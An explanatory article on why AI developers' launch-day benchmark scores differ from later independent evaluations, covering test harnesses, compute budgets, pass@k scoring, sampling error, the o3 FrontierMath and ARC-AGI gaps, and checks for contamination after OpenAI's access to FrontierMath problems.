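# Launch-Day Capability Claims and Later Independent Evaluation of Frontier AI Models

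## How a launch-day score is made and who checks it

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases an AI model, it usually publishes a table of test results the same day. Most of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A launch-day score is a benchmark result that the developer publishes when it announces or releases a model. Journalists, investors and people who forecast AI progress start using these scores within hours. Most outside tests, which someone other than the developer runs and publishes, come later, and their results sometimes differ from the launch-day scores.

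A score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model, and whoever sets up the run has to make many decisions, most of which have no obviously right answer. A gap between a launch-day score and a later independent one therefore does not by itself show that anyone cheated.

### From the model to the chart

One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 17 November as the release date of the follow-up, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of original and very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit.

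Whoever runs a test must first choose which version of the model to use. OpenAI writes that it tested its GPT models in its research environment or through its API (the interface programmers use to call a model), and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. The choice of version probably matters little for mathematics, but it matters a lot in the cybersecurity rows of the same table. There, OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Astra that customers got at launch refuses to write such attacks.

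A score also depends on which questions the model was given. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch reports scores on the private ones unless it states otherwise. A score of 97.6% would match 40 right answers out of 41. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more, so scores from before v2 are not comparable. Developers sometimes run only part of a benchmark. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, because of trouble with its infrastructure. In the table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the scores on one cybersecurity benchmark are based on different tasks for each company.

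The next choice is how much test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer, to allow. Most current models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort", which will raise the score slightly even if the settings differ only by chance. In its own runs, Epoch starts requiring an answer at 660,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem and stops the model at 1,000,000. OpenAI gives no such budget with its FrontierMath result.

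Limits like these can change a comparison. On a new set of recent browser flaws, OpenAI reports 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, a sevenfold lead. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a cap of 300 turns lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which cuts the lead to a bit more than threefold. The UK AI Security Institute has a related concern about safety testing. It wants readers to interpret any estimate of a model's cyber risk together with the compute budget behind it, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Differences in compute and model version also led to two very different scores for OpenAI's o3.

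The harness is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. Its effect depends heavily on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test of 198 questions, Epoch tried different prompts and sampling settings with one OpenAI model and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Anthropic found that a less obvious setting, a strict memory limit, can end a coding run over a momentary spike in memory use, even if the model would otherwise have finished the task. It then ran one benchmark under six resource settings.

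Grading on FrontierMath requires little judgment because the model submits a short Python function, and the value it returns is right or wrong. Many other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can shift the score. Even simple grading can go wrong. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a few older models scored 13% to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because they did not put their answers in the required format.

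Finally, the developer chooses which results to highlight. In its opening paragraph, OpenAI rounds 97.6% up to 98% and puts it beside two other near-perfect scores. The full table, further down, shows that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. To its credit, OpenAI published that result, but someone who reads only the top of the page will miss it.

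### One attempt, several attempts, or a vote

Language models answer with some randomness, so a model may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. There are three common ways to score repeated tries. Pass@1 is the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt, which evaluators often average over several attempts for a steadier estimate. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Under majority voting, the model answers each question several times, and only its most frequent answer counts.

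Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of five problems, with these invented results:

| Problem | Correct attempts out of 5 | Most frequent answer | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | right | yes |
| B | 4 | right | yes |
| C | 3 | right | yes |
| D | 1 | wrong | yes |
| E | 0 | wrong | no |

Thirteen of the 25 attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 52%. The vote gets three of the five problems right, or 60%. Pass@5 is 80%. All three scores are correct, but a chart comparing one company's pass@5 of 80% with another's pass@1 of 52% would not show which model is better.

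Which of these scores is most useful depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. An attacker can test whether an attack on a piece of software works, so pass@4 is relevant if they have four tries. Someone with an open mathematics question and no answer key can take a vote among several attempts, which takes several times the computation, but if only one attempt in five is right, they cannot tell which.

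OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is pass@1. For Sol that gives 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%, far above the reported 68.7%, so its failures must cluster on the same tasks. A reader who has only a pass@k figure therefore cannot calculate pass@1 from it, and the developer has to publish both.

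### How coarse a small test is

Suppose that two evaluators agreed on all of this. A score on a small benchmark would still be a rough measurement. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population of questions that nobody sees. The score then estimates how the model would do on that whole population, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss that comes from the luck of the draw. For questions that are simply right or wrong it is

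standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. With 40 problems and a score of 50%, this gives √(0.25/40), or about 7.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors to each side, so from about 35% to 65%. Each problem is worth 2.5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many problems, and getting it down to 2 points would take 625.

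Tests of this size carry real weight. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology for a widely used index of model ability, a physics benchmark with 40 problems makes up a tenth of the total. (The company runs each problem five times. This averages out the model's own randomness, but it doesn't turn 40 problems into 200.)

The formula is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For Astra's 40 correct answers out of 41, it gives a standard error of 2.4 points and an interval that runs past 100%. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual method, which relies on the central limit theorem, tends to dramatically understate uncertainty on small benchmarks. The Wilson interval, an older alternative that works better for small samples, gives a range of about 87% to 99.6% for the same result. At the low end, the model would miss about one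 such problem in eight.

Few launch charts help readers judge the sampling error in a score. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post on evaluation statistics, criticizes developers for nearly always showing a single standard error when they draw error bars at all. Such a bar covers the true value only about two times in three. Epoch's main plots also use one standard error. These error bars reflect only sampling error, so any uncertainty from the choice of harness or effort setting is additional.

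### Who ran the test

A developer has the most control over a score when it runs its own benchmark. In OpenAI's table, for example, Astra scores 63.9% on "Internal Database Migration Tasks" and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 57.8%. Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or tell whether the rival model got a fair setup. These scores are still some evidence, mostly about progress from one OpenAI model to the next.

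More often the developer runs a benchmark that someone else wrote. Other people can then repeat the test, which constrains the developer, though the developer still chooses the effort and the harness. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributes the difference to settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and sampling temperature they used.

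With pre-release access, an outside evaluator tests the model before the public can use it, and can control the harness and the grading. However, the developer chooses who gets access and for how long, may keep changing the model afterwards, and can choose what to quote. Astra's launch page, for example, is an advertisement that includes praise from the president of the ARC Prize Foundation and a member of Epoch's staff.

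A test is most independent when an outsider runs it on the version of the model released to customers, but its result can still be wrong.

A low score from an outside evaluator can reflect the conditions under which the model was tested. Epoch found that companies hosting open models often serve the newest ones badly, with cut-off answers and failed requests that lower the score. Safeguards can also interfere with testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused some of the evaluators' prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and some evaluators withheld their private questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts for 30 days.

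### The outside evaluators

Six organisations do much of the outside testing, and most of them depend on AI companies for money, customers or early access.

Epoch AI runs benchmarks itself, collects results from elsewhere, and combines many of them into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The results it produces itself cover only models that it can run. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

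The ARC Prize Foundation is the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles and, in the latest version, interactive environments. Individuals, foundations and AI labs fund it. ARC Prize announced five labs as new sponsors of the latest version, along with an academic panel to audit its testing. ARC Prize says sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden questions and no say over when results appear.

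LMArena ranks chat models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The venture-backed company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). It also sells an evaluation service. Sacra, an investment research firm, argues that this gives LMArena a reason to stay neutral, because the service would lose value if labs thought that rankings were for sale. That is plausible, but LMArena still needs outside scrutiny because some of the labs it ranks are paying customers.

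Artificial Analysis is a private company whose backers include the investor Nat Friedman and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. It tests models and the cloud services that host them. Five of the nine tests in its index are private.

METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free model access. It has done unpaid preliminary evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it occasionally tests a released model without the developer's involvement.

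The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with £66 million a year, gets access to leading models before deployment if the companies consent. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the British AI minister defended this voluntary system and declined to rule out a law.

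## Extra computing power and model version in the o3 scores

OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in a livestream on 20 December 2024. The company claimed that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 to customers on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model. Crouse (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's o3* that the model had done worse than OpenAI originally stated, and other outlets reported much the same.

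That reading is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had published a score close to Epoch's result four months before Epoch did. In the livestream, Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice president of research, said that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. But OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score for o3, which Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, put at 10% or less in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online essay by a former medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Chen and the press used the higher number.

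OpenAI still left out most of what readers need to interpret the higher number, such as how much computing power o3 used, how many attempts it made at each problem and what harness it ran in. Glazer wrote that Epoch itself didn't know what the higher score meant. He suggested it might reflect some combination of extreme compute, tools, the harness and majority voting.

The comparison with other models was also uneven. Epoch produced the scores below 2%, and nothing suggests that it gave those models resources like the ones behind o3's 25%. The higher o3 score was more than twelve times its predecessors' scores, while the lower one was perhaps five times as high, which would still have been a big jump.

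### Chance and the choice of questions

The two scores come from different sets of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which documents the original version of the benchmark, OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. With those numbers, the standard errors are

OpenAI's run: √(0.25 × 0.75 / 180) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

Epoch's run: √(0.10 × 0.90 / 290) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

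Difference between them: √(3.2² + 1.8²) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The gap of 15 points is about four times the last figure. If the two setups were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The calculation treats the two sets of problems as separate samples, but they overlap heavily. An unusually easy or hard draw of problems would therefore have pushed both scores the same way, which makes chance an even less likely explanation than the formula suggests.

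A rough count shows that the different problem sets, which Epoch names as one possible reason for the gap, can't explain all of it, even if the newer problems were harder. The main part of FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, had 300 problems, and Epoch's set contained all of them except ten that it had made public. Epoch's set therefore included at least 170 of the 180 older problems. A model that still solved a quarter of those would get about 42 right, without counting any newer problems, but Epoch's 10% corresponds to about 29 right answers in the whole set. So the released o3 must have done clearly worse on the older problems, even if it failed on every newer one.

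### The same gap with o3-mini

The gap was even larger for o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI (2025) released it on 31 January 2025 and wrote that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool. OpenAI called the numbers provisional, and the chart next to them showed the model's performance without tools. Epoch also tested o3-mini at high effort and got 11%. If OpenAI used the same 180 problems, the 21-point gap is more than five standard errors.

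The o3-mini case helps identify the cause because OpenAI made the claim on the day it released the model. With o3, OpenAI did four more months of work between the claim and the release. OpenAI does not specify exactly which version of o3-mini it ran, but a major change to the model is a less obvious explanation here.

The Python tool does not explain much either. Epoch's harness also lets models write and run Python code while working on a problem, and o3-mini still scored only 11%.

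*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cites a score of 20% for o3-mini at high effort when a problem counts as solved if any of eight tries is right. OpenAI reported 32% for a single attempt. Taking a vote among those eight tries could not have closed the gap, because a vote can only pick an answer that at least one try produced. However, a single "attempt" in an elaborate harness may include a lot of internal searching.

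Glazer gives the best direct evidence because he had the written reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run. He described it as extremely long, with an internal dialogue in which the model did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. He was also fairly sure that the public could not get this level of performance out of o3-mini. The essay's author had doubted that more reasoning time would help much, since the model seemed to go in circles in his own experiments. After reading Glazer's comment, he added a note to his essay calling the comment an interesting update.

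The scores on the harder problems fit this account. FrontierMath sorts its problems into tiers by difficulty, and OpenAI reported more than 28% on Tier 3, only slightly below the overall score of 32%. Epoch found that o3-mini at medium effort solved far more of the Tier 1 problems than of those in Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI's setup seems to have helped most on problems where a single mistake ruins a long solution. Another possible reason is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to many of the problems.

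OpenAI's release page for o3-mini also gives a rare like-for-like measurement of a harness's effect. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini at high effort scored 39% with Agentless, an open-source harness, and 61% with an internal harness that OpenAI had built to maximize the model's performance. The headline chart on the same page gives 48.9%. These are coding tasks, so the 22-point difference can't be assumed to apply to mathematics. But OpenAI evidently had an internal harness in January 2025 that could raise a model's score by about as much as the FrontierMath gap.

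### Computing power, harness or a different model

Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness or more test-time compute for o3. The published evidence isn't enough to separate these explanations, which overlap in practice because a harness that prompts a model to check its work and start again also makes it use more tokens.

Epoch AI presumably tested o3 in April 2025 with a cap of 100,000 tokens per problem. On 13 November 2025 it raised the cap tenfold, to the present 1,000,000, because models were increasingly reaching the limit. Such a cap can only lower a score, so Epoch's 10% may slightly understate what the released o3 could do.

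More attempts could also have contributed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* measures the share of problems in Tiers 1–3 that a model solves at least once over many runs. The share was 33% over 20 runs for o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI launched together with o3, and 46% over 32 runs for the later GPT-5. Gains were small after that, and many more attempts on a sample of ten problems that GPT-5 had not solved produced no successes.

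Judging by o4-mini, o3 may well have been able to solve a quarter of the problems at least once given enough tries. But it would have scored 25% only if OpenAI's setup could pick out the right answers without an answer key. A majority vote can sometimes do this, and so can a model that detects its own mistakes, as Glazer saw in the o3-mini run.

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 to be cheaper and more generally useful than the December version, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Such tuning can make a model worse at very hard problems, so it is a natural explanation for the drop from 25% to 10%.

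The lower score in OpenAI's December chart counts against this. If that score came from fairly ordinary settings, the December model scored 10% or less under them, and the released model scored about 10% in Epoch's test. In that case, the change of model made little difference on FrontierMath, and most of the gap comes from the computing power and the harness. The comparison is rough because OpenAI did not describe the conditions behind the lower score. Also, with 180 and 290 problems, sampling error could hide a real change of about five points in either direction, though it would be unlikely to hide a drop of 15 points.

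Which of these explanations is right hardly matters to customers, because they could not buy the setup that scored 25% at any price. OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation that the released o3 did not offer as much test-time compute as the December version had used.

Small differences on the same test also call for caution. Candid.Technology reports that o3-mini and o4-mini both did better than the full o3 on FrontierMath. o3-mini scored 11% against about 10% for o3, a difference of roughly three problems in 290, which is well within the sampling error.

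### The ARC-AGI-1 scores

OpenAI showed a second striking result in the December livestream, on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how the foundation, rather than OpenAI, ran this test, giving the model, which it later called o3-preview, 100 unpublished puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation tested the model at two levels of compute, allowing six attempts ("samples") at each puzzle in one and 1,024 in the other.

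Four months later the foundation tested the released o3 on the same kind of hidden set and published the results in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). It found much lower scores:

| Model and setting | Samples per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, lower compute | 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, higher compute | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |
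| Released o3, low effort | not listed | not listed | not listed | 41% |
| Released o3, medium effort | not listed | not listed | not listed | 53% |

The costs in the table are estimates, because o3-preview never had a price. ARC Prize now multiplies the number of tokens by $80 per million, the price of the later o3-pro. Such estimates can change a lot. In December 2024, ARC Prize put the cost of running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles at $6,677 (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). Its page now gives $66,772 for the same run. The token counts are a better guide to how much work the model did. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

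The token counts also show that the extra computing power went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, but the model made about 170 times as many attempts in the high-compute setting. Its score rose by 12 points, a little over 1.5 points for each doubling of compute, from a score that was already high.

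The released model's medium-effort setting is the fairest comparison with the preview. It scored about 23 points less than the preview's cheaper setting. With 100 puzzles, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the gap is more than three times the standard error of the difference. The released model returned no answer for seven puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. If it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well short of the preview's 75.7%.

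High effort might have closed more of the gap, but the test at that setting failed because the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, or about 30. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be the easier ones. Quoting the 82% without this explanation could make the released o3 look almost as good as the preview.

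ARC Prize wrote that OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one it tested in December. The foundation listed several changes. The released model could process images, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less test-time compute available. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, whereas it said that it had not trained the released model directly on them. (The training puzzles exist for this purpose and are separate from the hidden ones, so using them broke no rule.)

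It is unclear how much each change mattered. In December ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, so the effect of that training is unknown. The number of samples probably explains only part of the drop. At the rate of improvement between the preview's two settings, going from six samples to one would lower the score by about 4 points. The true effect could well be larger, since the first few extra attempts usually help more than later ones, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the 23-point drop. A change in the model, including its ARC training, seems a more likely cause here than on FrontierMath.

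The ARC case also shows that outside testing before release can measure a different model from the one later sold. ARC Prize ran the test itself on hidden puzzles, published the number of samples and tokens, and labelled the more expensive result as over the $10,000 limit for its public leaderboard. Its scores remain valid for o3-preview, but not for the product OpenAI went on to sell. Forecasters had good evidence of what a lab could do with a large budget in December 2024, but they needed a second test to know what customers would have in the spring of 2025.

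### How long a public model took to pass 25%

If OpenAI's 25% was a real measurement of an expensive setup, the next question is how far ahead that setup was of what the public could use. In Epoch's own tests, the first publicly available model that clearly reached 25% was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model that uses a lot of computing power on each answer. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that it scored 29% on Tiers 1–3, a record at the time. Google commissioned the evaluation, and Epoch kept editorial control.

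In Epoch's data, as archived by Our World in Data, the version that Epoch tested is dated 1 August 2025, a little over seven months after OpenAI's claim. GPT-5 is dated 7 August, so it could not have been first.

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in mid-July 2025, may have passed 25% earlier. Epoch AI found that it solved 49% of the Tier 1–3 problems at least once in 16 runs, but we can't tell from this figure how many it solved in a typical run. If it did pass 25%, the delay shrinks by about two weeks, to just under seven months.

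The match with OpenAI's claim is not exact. Epoch's staff had to enter the problems by hand in the Gemini app, where the model could search the web as well as run code, so the harness differed from the one in which o3 scored 10%. The 29% score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it is only one and a half standard errors above 25%. It is also below the 32% that OpenAI had claimed for o3-mini. A more cautious reader might count the claim as matched only with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025 and which scored 38%, plus or minus 3 points, in Epoch AI's tests. The delay would then be about eleven months, although Gemini 3 Pro may have benefited from Epoch's larger token budget.

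Deep Think's results also test what people inferred from o3's 25%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that when OpenAI announced the score, Glazer expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win a gold medal. The public version of Deep Think reached that level on FrontierMath, but it scored 61% on the 2025 IMO in Google's evaluation, which is worth a bronze medal. Epoch also gave it two harder problems from the 2024 IMO, and it solved neither in ten attempts at each. FrontierMath requires a number or another short answer, while the IMO requires a proof, and performance on the first turned out to be a poor predictor of performance on the second.

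Later models have surpassed these scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original problems of Tiers 1–3, twice what OpenAI had claimed for o3. That score predates Epoch's correction of June 2026, which changed 123 of the problems in these tiers and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). In September 2026, a headline in Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranked GPT-6 Astra first on mathematics benchmarks. Its near-perfect launch-day score was on Tier 4, which Epoch added to the benchmark after OpenAI announced o3.

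## Access to test questions and the funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new problems from more than 60 mathematicians. It kept the problems unpublished to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the answer to a question can repeat it without being able to solve the problem, so its score can overstate its ability. The paper that presented FrontierMath did not mention OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark and had many of the problems and their solutions by the time it announced o3.

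### How the arrangement became public

On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not disclose in the footnote that OpenAI had access to the problems. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that the mathematicians had not known who was paying. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to the contractor, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work.

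Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied with an apology. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes his admission that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on this material, and that Epoch held back some problems to check OpenAI's results independently.

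Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problem statements. Epoch could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI therefore had a practice set that its competitors could not get from Epoch without that permission.

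Besiroglu had described the 50 held-out problems in the present tense, as something that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but Epoch wrote in its clarification that it was still finalizing them. Elliot Glazer of Epoch believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on "the holdout set we are developing".

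Epoch's two accounts of its contract also differ. In his apology, Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding before the o3 launch. In the clarification, Epoch AI described a narrower restriction, under which it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch had asked for this permission before the November announcement and received it before the o3 announcement. The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

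Both accounts can be true, since the ban applied until OpenAI lifted it. But the blame is divided differently in the later account. OpenAI let the benchmark launch without giving its consent, and Epoch failed to tell its contributors something it was free to tell them. Epoch also conceded that when it announced the partnership in December, it had not explained who owned the problems or who could see them.

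### What the verbal agreement left open

An outsider can't easily check whether a company has kept a promise not to train on certain data. When Meyer wrote about the dispute on 21 January 2025, OpenAI had not said whether it used its access in training o3. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about human-level AI, wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly". Indirect use might include generating thousands of new practice problems that resemble the originals.

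As Besiroglu described it, the agreement also covered only training. A company with an answer key can still run the benchmark repeatedly with different prompts, harnesses and model versions, and keep whichever setup scores highest. This fits the setup to these particular problems without training on them.

Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good setups on 180 problems, and each would score 25% on average. If the 20 scores varied independently with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, the best score would be about 1.9 standard errors, or 6 points, too high. The actual excess would be smaller because all 20 setups face the same problems, so much of the chance error is common to all of them. The best setup's advantage would disappear on new problems.

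OpenAI's access seems unlikely to fully explain why o3 scored 25% in December and about 10% in Epoch's test. Memorised solutions would have inflated both scores, because OpenAI could also see most of the problems in Epoch's test. Memorisation would therefore leave most of the gap unexplained, unless OpenAI's later work had erased what the model had memorised. A harness fitted to the visible problems is a more likely explanation, because it would have raised only OpenAI's own score, but it is hard to see how fitting alone could add 15 points.

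### Comparing visible and held-out problems

Held-out questions are test questions, or their solutions, that the developer has not been given. They make a simple check possible. An evaluator runs a model on the whole benchmark and compares its score on the problems the developer could see with its score on the rest. The model version, the harness and the token budget are the same for both groups, so none of the differences that complicated the o3 case can affect the result. What remains is

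score on visible problems − score on held-out problems = benefit of access + difference in difficulty + chance

If the two groups are equally hard, a clearly positive gap points to contamination or to a setup fitted to the visible problems.

The held-out part of FrontierMath has changed since the clarification. By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, it listed OpenAI as having the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to all but 53. Tier 4 was better protected because Epoch held back both the questions and the solutions for 20 of its 48 private problems. OpenAI had the other 28 with their solutions.

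Epoch AI has published this comparison for several of OpenAI's models. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once in two runs, five of them held out. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Problems with solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
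|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. Contamination would instead raise scores on the problems OpenAI had received, and only the Tiers 1–3 results show a gap in that direction.

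The standard errors for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3 are

Visible problems: √(0.52 × 0.48 / 237) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

Held-out problems: √(0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 6.8 percentage points

Difference between them: √(3.2² + 6.8²) ≈ 7.5 percentage points

The 10-point gap is 1.3 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, nearly one time in five, so Epoch AI called it not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the result is compatible with either no benefit from access or a large one.

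This test can reliably detect only a large benefit. An observed gap becomes significant at the usual 5% level when it reaches about two standard errors, which here means 15 points. A true benefit of 15 points would reach that threshold only half the time, because chance lowers the observed gap as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true benefit would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 21 points. The test would miss a benefit of 10 points about three times in four, although a benefit of that size would matter a good deal to anyone comparing two companies' models.

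The small number of held-out problems causes most of this uncertainty. If OpenAI had the solutions to half of the 290 problems instead of four-fifths, the threshold for significance would drop from 15 points to between 11 and 12, and the test would still miss most effects of ordinary size. A reader could estimate GPT-5.4 Pro's ability from its held-out score of 42% alone, but the confidence interval for that score runs from about 28% to 55%, which includes the overall score of 50%.

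### Why the Tier 4 results don't settle the matter

Tier 4 has even fewer problems. The standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so access would need to raise scores by around 40 points for an 80% chance of detection. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 30 points lower on the visible problems. Fisher's exact test, which counts all the ways 18 solved problems could fall into the two groups, gives a p-value of about 7%, consistent with Epoch's statement that the difference isn't significant. By the simple formula, the difference is a little over two standard errors, or just about significant, but that formula is unreliable for samples this small. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Fisher's exact test gives about 3%.

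Having the answers should not make a model 30 points worse at the problems, so the negative gap presumably comes from chance or from a difference in difficulty. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier for these models. Three results in the same direction are not strong confirmation of this, because the models faced the same 48 problems and tended to solve the same ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, for instance, solved 11 of the 13 problems that any earlier model had solved. If the held-out set happened by chance to contain more problems that these models could solve, all three rows of the table would be affected.

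Contamination can go undetected when the held-out problems are easier than the visible ones. If their easiness raised held-out scores by 40 points, and access to solutions raised scores on the visible problems by 10, held-out scores would be 30 points higher, which is the gap Epoch found for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch was right that it had found no evidence of overfitting, but the Tier 4 results don't prove that there was none.

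Errors in the benchmark add to the doubt. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems that the model should have been credited with solving. Each of the 20 held-out problems is worth five percentage points. All the results in the table also predate the corrections of June 2026. If the faulty problems were mostly in the visible group, that group would have looked harder than it was.

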